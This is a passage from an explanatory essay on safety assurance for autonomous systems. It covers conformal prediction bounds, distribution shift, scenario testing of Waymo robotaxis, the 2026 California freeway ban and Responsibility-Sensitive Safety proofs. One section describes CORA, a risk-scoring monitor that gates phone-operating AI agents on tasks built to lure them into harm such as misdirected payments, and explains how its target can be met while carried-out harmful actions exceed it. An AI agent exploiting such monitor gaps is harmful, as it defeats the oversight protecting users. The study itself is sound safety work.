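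The proof requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, which means that any ordering of them is equally likely. Independent cases from an unchanging source are exchangeable, but 99 successive video frames of one pedestrian do not count as 99 separate cases.

If the engineers rank the new error together with the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. When its rank is 95 or lower, at most 94 old errors are smaller, so the new error is no larger than the 95th smallest old error. The chance of this is 95 in 100. For other values of n and a, the chance is the chosen rank divided by n + 1, which is at least 1 − a because the engineers rounded the rank up. Ties between errors can only raise this chance.

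The proof doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy, so even a poor predictor gets a valid bound, though a wide one. If the 95th smallest error were 4 metres, the car might find no path through a crowd and stop, which roboticists call the freezing problem.

### How many cases a small error probability requires

There are only n old errors, so the rank cannot exceed n. This requires

(n + 1)(1 − a) ≤ n

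a ≥ 1/(n + 1).

Conformal prediction can give a finite bound from n past cases only if a, the allowed probability that the next error exceeds the bound, is at least 1/(n + 1). A finite bound therefore requires at least 19 cases when a is 5%, 999 when it is 0.1%, and 999,999 when it is one in a million. With exactly that many cases, the bound is the largest error so far.

Conformal prediction needs a million cases, a third of what the rule of three requires for the same failure rate at 95% confidence, but its guarantee is weaker. The figure of one in a million is an average over all the samples the engineers might have collected. There is a 37% chance that the true probability of exceeding the largest error in their particular sample is above one in a million. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 3 million cases, as many as the rule of three requires.

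*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) similarly links conformal prediction to counting failures. If engineers set the bound at a rank that leaves the k worst of N test runs beyond it, the corresponding error probability is (k + 1)/(N + 1).

Conformal prediction would still need about ten million recorded trips to guarantee that a car has fatal crashes as rarely as human drivers do, which is very roughly once in ten million ten-mile trips. The method is more useful for setting safety margins against errors that are common enough to measure.

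### What the guarantee leaves open

The true coverage, meaning the share of future pedestrians who will stay inside their circles, depends on which cases the engineers happened to hold out. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of uses in robotics, explains that true coverage follows a beta distribution, which narrows as the number of held-out cases grows. With 99 cases and a 5% target, there is a 44% chance that true coverage is below 95%, and about a 2.5% chance that it is below 90%. With 999 cases, it will usually lie between about 93.6% and 96.3%. Engineers who want 95% confidence that coverage is at least 95% can choose a higher rank, such as the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th when they have 99 cases.

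Coverage is also an average over kinds of pedestrian. Suppose 5% of pedestrians are children, who change direction more suddenly than adults. Circles that contain 98% of adults but only 38% of children contain 95% of pedestrians overall. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found this pattern in predictions about Alzheimer's patients, where good coverage of the majority hid poor coverage of high-risk groups. Its corrections restored the target coverage for most of these groups but not for the rarest, which had fewer than 20 patients to calibrate on.

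The engineers could calibrate the bound for children separately. They would need at least 19 children for a 5% bound, or about 380 pedestrians in total. But they cannot do this for every situation, because an exact combination of positions, speeds and light levels never recurs, so there are no earlier cases to rank. *A Gentle Introduction* cites proofs that guaranteeing coverage case by case is impossible for arbitrary continuous data. A partial remedy is to divide each error by an estimate of how hard the case was to predict. A running child then gets a larger circle than an adult waiting at a crossing, although the guarantee still holds only on average.

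Finally, the bound covers a single prediction, while a trip may involve thousands of related ones. Engineers can divide the allowed error probability among the predictions, which is valid however the errors are related. To limit the chance of any error in 1,000 predictions to 5%, they must limit each prediction's chance of error to 0.005%, which requires at least 19,999 recorded trips. Alternatively, they can score each trip by its largest error. Each trip then counts as one case, so 19 recorded trips are enough for a 5% bound, though the resulting circles may be very large.

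### Planning and verification

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) builds these bounds into a planner for a simulated car at a junction with four pedestrians. A neural network predicted where the pedestrians would walk. Twice a second, the planner looked for a path that stayed at least a set safety distance plus the conformal bound away from each predicted position. The allowed chance of failure was 5% over 30 steps, or 1 in 600 per step. With 1,500 recordings to calibrate on, the bound was the 1,499th smallest error.

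The car came closer than the safety distance in 1 of 100 test runs. That is below the permitted 5%, but the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 4.7%, so the margin is small. The theory also does not fully cover the test, because the runs lasted 60 steps rather than 30 and the planner could relax its constraint when it found no permissible path.

Dividing the error probability among steps also makes the circles larger than necessary. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) presents a planner with tighter regions. They contained 973 of 1,000 test trajectories, compared with 984 for the earlier method. In one example the new planner reached its destination, while the earlier one found no path that met its safety constraints.

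For verification, engineers score each run by how close the system came to breaking a written requirement, such as a minimum distance from other vehicles. If the conformal bound on this score falls on the safe side, the next run will meet the requirement with probability at least 1 − a. The survey by Lindemann and colleagues also describes monitors that predict violations while the system is running. In a simple illustration, a robot had to reach two locations it knew only from noisy sensors. The researchers repeated the calibration 500 times with each of three sample sizes, aiming for 95% coverage. Coverage was 96.3% with 100 calibration cases, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000, about as much variation as chance would produce.

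### Conformal risk control

Conformal prediction treats every error beyond the bound as equally bad. Conformal risk control replaces this yes-or-no outcome with a loss, such as the share of pedestrians that a detector misses in a street scene. The engineers adjust a setting, for instance how confident the detector must be before it reports a pedestrian. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, they choose the least cautious setting for which

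(total loss on the n held-out cases + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ a.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most a. With 999 scenes and a target of 1%, the losses can total at most 9. The extra 1 in the formula stands for the worst possible loss on the new case, so the target still cannot be below 1/(n + 1).

The guarantee requires that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that without this condition, the true risk can exceed the target by almost any amount. For example, a stricter filter on a medical chatbot's statements might remove true statements and leave false ones, which would raise the share of false statements among those that remain. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to such cases and kept the share of false statements at or below the target on a set of medical questions. Its guarantee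 needs other conditions, including that replacing one calibration case barely changes the chosen setting.

#### A test with phone-operating agents

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies risk control to AI agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing. One model scores the risk of each action the agent proposes. The phone carries out actions that score below a threshold, and a second model decides whether to cancel the others, reconsider them or ask the user. In one experiment, the researchers calibrated the threshold on 1,075 cases with a 5% target, so it could let through at most 52 harmful actions in those cases.

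They then tested the system on 150 tasks designed to lead agents into harm, such as sending money to the wrong person. The harm rate was 4.37%, and the system achieved the right outcome on 79.8% of tasks. Mixing in 150 ordinary tasks reduced the harm rate to 2.19%. The system intervened needlessly at a rate of 19.2% on the harmful tasks, but only 0.4% on the ordinary ones.

A harm rate below 5% is weak evidence that the calibration helped, because some agents stayed below that level without it. On the harmful tasks, AutoGLM, a phone-operating agent, had a harm rate of 3.58% and OpenAI's GPT-5 had 0.40%, although they achieved the right outcome on only 44.4% and 37.5% of tasks, respectively. The test tasks were also written separately from the calibration data, which makes the test more demanding but means the exchangeability assumption may not hold.

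The paper says a 1% target means that at most 1% of the actions an agent carries out are harmful, but the formula counts harmful actions as a share of all *proposed* actions. If the system blocks half the proposals, the agent could meet the target even if 2% of the actions it carries out are harmful. Either rate would be high for an agent that takes thousands of actions and can make irreversible payments.

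An average error rate can also hide errors in the most dangerous part of an action. If an agent fills in ten fields to send an email, an average error rate of 5% per field could mean that the recipient is wrong half the time and the other nine fields are always right. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) therefore sets separate limits for different kinds of field, such as recipients, accounts and passwords.

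Calibration also cannot make an inaccurate model useful. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates how many answers a model must withhold to meet a target. If it gets a share m of its answers wrong, and the target is a, it must withhold at least

(m − a) ÷ (1 − a)

of them. One language model had an error rate of 24% when picking out names in text, so it would have to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers to reach 10%. Even that would require it to know exactly which answers were wrong.

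### When the cases are no longer alike

All these guarantees can fail under distribution shift. If engineers calibrate the circles in summer, pedestrians hurrying across an icy road in January may end up outside them far more than 5% of the time. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) write in *When Environments Shift* that the guarantees "collapse" after such a change.

The car can also cause the shift. Lindemann and colleagues assumed in their junction test that the car's movements did not affect pedestrians' behaviour, but a pedestrian who crosses calmly in front of a slow car may run or turn back when a fast one approaches. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) describe a "chicken-and-egg" problem in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. When the observed errors are small, the engineers shrink the circles, so the car drives closer to people.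 People then behave differently, and the old errors no longer apply.

Their solution is to start with very large circles and change the car's behaviour in stages, collecting new data each time. Before each change, they enlarge the bound by the most that the change could shift a pedestrian's path. Suppose each extra metre per second of speed shifts the path by at most 0.3 metres. A plan that is 2 metres per second faster would then need a bound 0.6 metres larger. This works only if the engineers know that limit, and a startled person may react more strongly than anyone in the recordings.

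#### Weighting the old cases

If engineers know how the mix of situations has changed, they can give more weight to the old cases that resemble the new conditions, as in importance sampling. Suppose 10% of the calibration cases were at night, but half of the new driving will be. Each night case gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5, and each day case gets 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.56. With these unequal weights, 1,000 cases provide about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones. The engineers have to assume that they know the new mix and that predictions are wrong as often in any given situation as before. Weighting cannot help if they have no night cases.

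The new mix is easier to calculate when the shift comes from the system's own choices. Prinster and colleagues start with an AI system that is already safe enough and compare how often the old and new versions would take each action. The software provides both probabilities, so engineers can compute the weights without guessing how the world has changed, though they still have to assume that the situations stay the same. In one test, a small language model proposed sequences for a simulated biological design problem. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the design rules. The method kept the rate close to chosen targets, but the designs improved only at targets above 60%. A failure rate that high may be acceptable when each failure only wastes a test, but not when the system is operating on a road.

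When engineers don't know the exact change, they can use robust conformal prediction, which enlarges the bound to cover every change up to a size they choose in advance. A large size can make the bound infinite. Rahaman and colleagues try to keep the enlargement small by observing a condition such as traffic density and generating artificial calibration data to match it. The bound then has to cover only the difference between the artificial data and reality, but engineers still have to estimate that difference.

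#### Adapting during use

Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about how conditions change. After each prediction, the system compares the actual error with the bound and adjusts the error probability it uses next:

new a = old a + g × (target − miss),

where g sets the speed of adjustment, and miss is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5% and a g of 0.01, each miss lowers a by 0.0095, which widens the next circle, and each success raises it by 0.0005. After six misses in a row, a falls below zero and the bound becomes infinite, so the car would have to stop.

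This guarantees the target only on average over a long period, so misses may still cluster in the first seconds of a snowstorm, when a reliable bound matters most. *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses an adaptive bound to decide when a robot should switch to a safety fallback, and derives a guarantee for runs of limited length. With a g of 0.05 and a target of 5%, the allowance for adaptation adds 20 percentage points to the permitted share of misses over 100 steps and 2 points over 1,000. This guarantee still assumes that the new run is exchangeable with earlier ones.

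The method also needs prompt feedback. A car's sensors show within a second where a pedestrian went, but an AI agent may never receive a signal that it shared someone's private data. In tests with language models, Kotte found that adaptation reduced violations of the target from 60% to 4% when the data changed gradually. When a model switched to a different dataset, adaptation missed the target in 14 of 16 cases, the same number as a fixed threshold. A separate monitor, which checked every answer against the correct one, withheld certification in all 16 cases.

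### Detecting unfamiliar situations

A car can sometimes detect that its guarantee no longer applies and slow down, stop or request help. Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike those the system learned from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) points out that staying within the operating domain is not enough. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have too few training examples for the car to recognise it. The car may also have failed to learn a sign that appeared often in its training data, and a detector that looks only for unusual images could miss that failure.

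Engineers can use conformal prediction to limit false alarms. They score how unusual each held-out normal image is and set the alarm threshold at one of the highest scores. The false-alarm rate has to be very low, because at 0.1% a car that checks ten images a second would have a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. But this calibration does not bound how many dangerous images the detector will miss, since engineers have no representative sample of situations they have not foreseen. General-purpose AI has no fixed operating domain, so even defining which inputs are normal is hard.

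A detector can also miss a change in people's behaviour that leaves the images looking the same. If a new bus stop leads pedestrians to dash across a familiar street, the first sign of trouble may be a series of prediction errors. Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring throughout a system's life, with a plan for how to respond to each alert.

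## Testing against chosen scenarios

A monitor can detect an unfamiliar situation only once the car is in it. Engineers try to anticipate dangerous situations before release by listing them and testing the car in each one.

### From a street to a test

Engineers start with the operating domain, because it determines which situations matter. A robotaxi that never uses roundabouts does not need a roundabout test. They then list the types of situation that could lead to a crash. Crash records show how collisions already happen. In a hazard analysis, engineers go through the car's functions and work out what would happen if each one acted wrongly or too late. Experts add what they know about the software and the streets, such as a junction where low sun dazzles the cameras.

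Engineers first describe each type in plain words, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". They call this a functional scenario. A logical scenario gives a range for each quantity. For example, the car might travel at 10 to 25 mph, and the pedestrian might walk at 1 to 3 metres per second and appear 5 to 50 metres ahead. A concrete scenario fixes every value, so engineers can run and repeat it.

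Trying ten values for each of these three quantities takes 1,000 tests. Adding seven more quantities, such as the slope of the road and the height of the van, raises the number to 10 billion. Engineers therefore concentrate on the most informative tests. At 25 mph, a car that starts braking hard after half a second stops in about 14.5 metres, while one that takes a full second needs about 20. Both can stop easily for a pedestrian 50 metres away and neither can for one at 10 metres, so their results differ only when the pedestrian is between about 15 and 20 metres away.

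Most tests run in simulation. Engineers repeat some of them on a track with dummies to check the simulator, and use road driving to find scenarios missing from the list.

Scoring is hard because a good driver sometimes breaks a rule to avoid a crash. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) proposes two types of rule. A car fails outright if it causes a collision while everyone else is behaving reasonably. If another road user behaves unreasonably, a collision may be unavoidable, so each test gets a severity score and the assessor judges the whole set together. Myers and Saigol designed these rules for MUSICC, a British library of scenarios meant for vehicle approval.

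### Two international standards

ISO 34502, the international standard for this kind of testing, offers two ways to set a safety objective, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022). A company can limit how often the car behaves hazardously, such as once in a stated number of hours. Or it can require the car to prevent every crash that a model of a competent and careful driver would prevent. A car can meet a limit on the overall rate while handling one situation badly, if it handles many others well. Comparing the car with the driver model reveals that failure but doesn't measure the total risk.

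ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. A camera may work exactly as intended and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether the system handles them safely, as Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) explain in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*. For known hazardous situations, engineers must find the conditions that trigger the failure, reduce the risk and verify the result. They must also search for unknown ones, for example with randomised simulation. The aim is to shrink both groups until the residual risk is acceptable.

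The standard can require a search, but nobody can prove that a search has found everything. Hodge and colleagues try to widen the search with language models. One model proposes scenarios from a description of the system and its surroundings, a second criticises them, and the simulation results guide the next proposals. This method found more unusual and hazardous cases than the simpler methods they compared it with, but it does not measure how often any of those cases would occur.

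### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

Waymo's tests cover situations in which another road user does something surprising and the car has to brake or swerve urgently. To list these situations, engineers combined types of road user, manoeuvre and road layout, then removed combinations that could not occur in the operating domain or could not lead to a conflict. They compared the rest with national crash databases, recordings of ordinary drivers' crashes and near misses, and data from Waymo's own cars.

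When Waymo prepared to move from suburban Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco and central Phoenix, its engineers looked for differences. Crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times more common in San Francisco than in Chandler, so the engineers added tests in which someone breaks out of a crowd into the car's path. Double-parked delivery trucks were also more common, so they added a test in which a person jumps from the back of one.

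#### The attentive driver

Waymo compares its system with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a computer model of a driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the danger. The model's reaction times come from data on human drivers who were watching the road. No person drives this attentively all the time. Waymo simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts whichever turns out best, although a real driver would have to choose without knowing the outcome. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, replacing the driver who had to react with the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%.

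Waymo sorted its scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. To pass, the car had to do at least as well as the model in every group, on both the number of collisions and the number likely to cause serious injury. It also had to match the model across all conflicts with vehicles and across all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. In conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, Waymo gave the model a faster reaction time, which makes the test stricter. It also counted a collision with a child as serious if the predicted chance of serious injury was at least 1.5%, compared with 10% for other pedestrians.

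#### The results

The car passed in every group across more than 13,000 simulated scenarios. Just under half involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Most of the simulations used sensor data that Waymo had recorded on a test track, and engineers repeated about 70 scenarios on a real track with dummies to check that the simulator did not understate collisions.

Kusano and colleagues report that the car passed but not how many collisions the car and the model each had, so nobody outside the company can tell how wide the margin was. Waymo also decides how fast the model reacts, and so how hard the test is. Myers and Saigol object more broadly that a reference driver is difficult to build and itself needs verification. They also fear that if a car had to beat the model in every scenario, companies would end up copying the model. Waymo avoids this by comparing totals within each group of scenarios. But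 one group combines left turns, right turns and vehicles crossing straight ahead, so a car could do badly on left turns and make up for it on the others.

Interpreting test results still requires considerable judgement. For example, in a group of tests with crossing pedestrians, the new software had more simulated collisions than the previous version. Engineers found that it was braking early and hard where the old version had braked lightly and passed close by. They made no changes because they considered the new behaviour more cautious and the car still met the criterion.

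The tests leave out sensor failures, crashes that result when the car swerves or stops in front of someone else, and any danger the car itself creates. In 2022 they also left out freeways. Waymo uses other methods for some of these, including hazard analysis and simulated replays of recorded driving.

### The Michigan competency test

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan proposed an outside assessment with two parts. The first, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a driving licence test and checks basic skills such as following another car or yielding to a pedestrian. The second estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic by rare-event sampling. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. That is partly because most driving is ordinary, but it is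 still a good reason to test ordinary situations as well as strange ones.

In the cut-in test, another car moves into the lane ahead of the car being tested. Each case is defined by the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds. The assessors calculate how hard the tested car would have to brake to avoid a collision and sort the cases into five levels of risk. They skip the trivial level, which requires little or no response, and the infeasible level, in which no car could avoid the crash. They sample cases from the other three levels, and the car must pass every test.

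Each pass also counts as evidence about similar cases, over a narrower range when the case is harder. Once the passed tests cover enough of the possible cases, the assessors certify the skill at a calculated level of confidence. In the cut-in example, they assume no failure is hidden near a passed test, so the result mostly measures how thoroughly the tests cover the range. Software can break that assumption. The roundabout fault that Liu and colleagues found in Autoware appeared only when another car edged in at a particular position, so tests on either side of that position might have missed it.

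The assessors also examine how the car passes each test. Stopping a few centimetres from a pedestrian avoids a collision but frightens people, while braking much harder than necessary may cause the vehicle behind to hit the car.

Liu and colleagues added the second part because they consider chosen scenarios insufficient on their own. Passing a driving test shows that someone has basic skills, but nobody can work out their crash rate from the result.

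### Frequencies and failure rates

Suppose a robotaxi passes all 1,000 tests in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. If engineers drew those tests in proportion to how such encounters happen on real streets, and the simulator is accurate, they can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the car hits fewer than 0.3% of these pedestrians. To get a rate per mile, they also need to know how often pedestrians step out. If it happens once every 1,000 miles, the bound is three collisions per million miles, but if it happens once every 10,000 miles, the bound falls to 0.3 per million.

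If engineers picked the tests for their difficulty, even the 0.3% has no basis. Myers and Saigol therefore ask for the frequency of each type of situation and the likelihood of each specific version of it. The assessor can then check that no single type of situation causes harm more often than the regulator allows. Waymo's scenarios have no frequencies attached, and Kusano and colleagues say the tests are not meant to estimate a crash rate.

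### Estimating what the list lacks

Frequencies help only with situations on the list. Road data can also show how much is missing from it, through a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new type is

number of types seen exactly once ÷ number of observations.

Suppose engineers sort 1,000 conflicts between test cars and other road users into types, and find that 20 types occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next conflict will be of a new type is 20 ÷ 1,000, or 2%. This is because any of the 1,000 conflicts could have come last, and it would have been new only if its type appeared nowhere else in the data, which is true of 20 of them. If the cars have one conflict every 5,000 miles, they should meet a new type about once every 250,000 miles. A fleet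 driving four million miles a week would meet about 16 new types a week at first.

The estimate depends on how engineers define a type, because merging similar types leaves fewer that occur only once. Like the rule of three, it assumes that future driving resembles the driving in the data. It measures how common the missing situations are, not how dangerous they are, and the missing 2% of conflicts could cause most of the deaths.

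Waymo ran a related check before opening in San Francisco and central Phoenix. It reviewed 419 cases in which a test operator had taken over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have collided after another road user did something unexpected. Waymo's list of scenarios did not cover 106 of these cases, or 25%. In 46 of those 106, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the engineers had not included.

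Waymo then added scenarios for the missing events, so the enlarged list misses less than 25% of events, though how much less is unclear. If the 46 were all of one type and the other 60 were each of a different type, the Good-Turing estimate of the share still missing would be 60 ÷ 419, or 14%. If every missing type had occurred at least twice, it would be zero. Kusano and colleagues do not give the counts needed to choose between these figures. They express high confidence that the list is representative, which is hard to reconcile with its missing a quarter of the events shortly before launch.

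### Waymo's freeway service in 2026

Waymo began taking passengers onto California freeways in November 2025, after years of testing there (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*). In April and May 2026, its cars entered freeway construction zones at least 13 times. The incidents happened in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). Some cars drove past ramp closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). One passenger wrote on 19 May that his car had "blasted through cones" (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

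On 20 April, Waymo's safety committee started reviewing an entry from 11 April and five other events, according to Neowin. Freeway rides continued for another month. SFist (2026) reported on 22 May that Waymo was suspending them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. In June the company recalled 3,871 cars to change their software, according to TechSpot's *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones*. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that the cars began returning to freeways at the end of July.

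On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" because of their "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, as quoted in MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

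The order became public on 17 November. Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. To resume in California, it must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in their operating domain. As of 18 November, the department had given no timetable.

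#### A good average and a repeated failure

None of this contradicts Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, because that comparison leaves out freeways and counts only crashes. Waymo says the entries on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries.

Even if such entries did injure people, Waymo's overall advantage over human drivers would shrink only slightly. Suppose its cars entered 100 freeway work zones a year, roughly the pace of April and May, and one entry in 50 seriously injured or killed a worker. That would add two serious crashes a year, or one every six months. The fleet drives about 200 million miles a year. Over that distance, Waymo's benchmark implies about 43 serious crashes for human drivers, and its own record implies about two. With the two extra crashes, Waymo would still be about 90% below the benchmark.

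Waymo's collision avoidance tests, at least in their 2022 form, would not have revealed the problem either, because they check how the car responds when someone else does something surprising, whereas at a closed ramp the car itself makes the mistake.

#### Two readings of the ban

On one reading, the department did what a regulator should do when a company's fix fails. Waymo had already recalled its cars to stop them from entering construction zones, and they entered them again. Workers in those zones have no vehicle around them and gain nothing from the ride. The lack of injuries is weak reassurance because, even if all 16 reported entries were harmless, the chance of injury per entry could still be as high as about 17%. The order was also narrow, since Waymo could continue on surface streets, where it provides more than half a million trips a week.

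On the other reading, the department reacted to a few striking events without weighing the alternative. Waymo called them "largely isolated incidents", and the software update may have helped a great deal. At the rate seen in spring, the cars would have entered about 30 work zones between late July and early November, whereas the reports describe three cars entering one closure. That comparison is rough, because the department refers to repeated incursions and freeway service returned only gradually. Some passengers will now use human-driven cars on the same freeways. Human drivers also enter closed work zones, but in its statement, as reported, the department does not compare Waymo with them.

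The first reading is the more convincing defence of the order. Under the limit that Myers and Saigol propose on harm from each type of situation, a company could not offset a repeated failure at work zones with good driving elsewhere. The second reading matters more for deciding when to lift the order. Testing cannot show that a car will never enter a closure, so the department needs to set a tolerable rate. If it chose one entry per 1,000 closures, then by the rule of three Waymo would have to encounter 3,000 closures without entering any. It could do much of this testing in simulation and with specialists behind the wheel, provided that the closures varied in layout, signs and lighting as real ones do.

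## Proving that a system is safe

A car that passes 3,000 closed work zones without entering any of them may still enter as many as 1 in 1,000. A mathematical proof can rule out a failure altogether, but only for a model of the car and the road. Engineers then have to show that the model matches the real car and road.

### What a proof needs

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs to a proof: a model of the system, a model of its surroundings and a precisely written requirement. For a robotaxi's emergency brake, the system model might state that the brakes act within half a second of a warning. The model of the surroundings might limit how fast pedestrians run, and the requirement might be that the car never hits anyone who steps out at least 20 metres ahead. A program called a verifier then checks whether the requirement holds in every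 case the models allow. If it doesn't, the verifier usually produces a counterexample, a sequence of events that ends with the requirement being broken, which helps engineers fix the design.

The two main techniques are model checking and theorem proving. A model checker explores every state the model can reach, which works best when the model has few states. In theorem proving, a person or a program writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program, the proof checker, confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that people then have to trust only the checker, not whoever wrote the proof.

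Engineers usually let a system's surroundings do anything within stated limits, rather than trying to predict what they will do. Wide limits make the proof apply to more real situations, but they also make the verifier report failures that would never happen, such as a crash with a car that stops instantly. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the variables that matter in rush-hour traffic.

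Ordinary software is easier to prove safe than a robot, because it runs on a machine whose behaviour engineers know, whereas a robot's designers only partly know its surroundings. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) makes this comparison and cites seL4, an operating-system kernel that researchers checked mathematically against a full specification. The US defence research agency DARPA put seL4 and other verified components into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, where they withstood sustained attacks by professional hackers.

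Even a computer can depart from its model. In an attack known as Rowhammer, a program reads some rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, and no proof about the software rules this out. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a similar, older objection that deductive proof suits algorithms only as logical structures. The objection applies to a car because its software runs on a physical machine.

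### A provably safe following distance

The best-known model of this kind for driving is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the Israeli company Mobileye presented in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted driverless cars to have at most one death per billion hours of driving, and calculated that it would take about 30 billion miles of road testing to support a claim that cars met this target. By the rule of three, supporting the claim with 95% confidence would take 90 billion miles.

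Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns the legal duty of care into five rules. For instance, a car must not hit anyone from behind or cut in recklessly, and must be careful where it cannot see far. RSS guarantees only that the car will never cause a crash. It can't prevent every crash, because a car with traffic on all sides cannot escape a neighbouring car that swerves into it.

The rule about not hitting anyone from behind requires a minimum gap. In the worst case, the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The car behind keeps accelerating until it responds, and then brakes only as hard as the model guarantees. The safe gap is

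d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² ÷ 2b − f² ÷ 2m,

where v is the speed of the car behind, f the speed of the car in front, t the response time, a the greatest acceleration during that time, b the weakest braking by the car behind and m the hardest braking by the car in front. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (45 mph). The car behind takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates by at most 2 m/s² until then, and afterwards brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The gap must be

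20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² + 21² ÷ 8 − 20² ÷ 16

= 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25

= 40.4 metres,

or about two seconds of driving.

The proof shows that the gap is smallest either at the start or after both cars have stopped. Once the two cars have the same speed, the one in front slows down faster, so the gap keeps shrinking until both stop. It is therefore enough that some gap remains at the end, which the formula ensures. RSS requires the car behind to start braking within its response time whenever the gap falls below d, and to keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Each dangerous episode therefore starts from a gap of d, so the same calculation applies. By induction, the car behind never hits the one in front, however long the trip.

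*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reproduces the result in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. Its proof covers movement along a lane but not sideways. The work also includes monitors that check whether cars in a simulator move as the model assumes.

#### The same proof on a slippery road

If the road is slippery and the car behind can brake at only 2.5 m/s², the third term rises from 55.1 to 88.2 metres, and the safe gap rises from 40.4 to 73.5 metres. A robotaxi that still kept a gap of 40.4 metres could hit the stopped car in front at about 29 mph, even though the theorem is correct, because its assumption about how hard the robotaxi can brake would be false.

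A slippery road usually reduces the braking of the car in front too. If that car can brake at no more than 3.4 m/s², 40.4 metres is still enough. The gap can be too short when the car in front has better grip, for example because it has winter tyres or reaches a dry patch while the robotaxi is on wet leaves. Even on a dry road, the car in front could hit a stationary lorry and stop almost at once, exceeding the limit of 8 m/s².

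Engineers could allow for this by assuming no limit on how hard the car in front can brake. On a dry road the gap would then be 65.4 metres. Other drivers would keep moving into a gap that long, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say normal traffic could not flow. They want regulators to choose the limits, with separate values for rain, ice and snow. The formula does not detect ice, so the robotaxi would need another way to recognise it before using the value for ice.

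The proof also assumes that the car correctly detects where other vehicles are. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose at least two independent sensing systems, and estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate them. The estimate is plausible if the systems fail independently. By the rule of three, 96,000 hours without a failure would support a failure rate of at most one hour in 32,000 for each system, and two independent systems with that rate would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But fog and spray can blind cameras and laser sensors together, and as with several versions of one program, 100,000 hours are far too few to confirm independence.

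### Aircraft collision avoidance and neural networks

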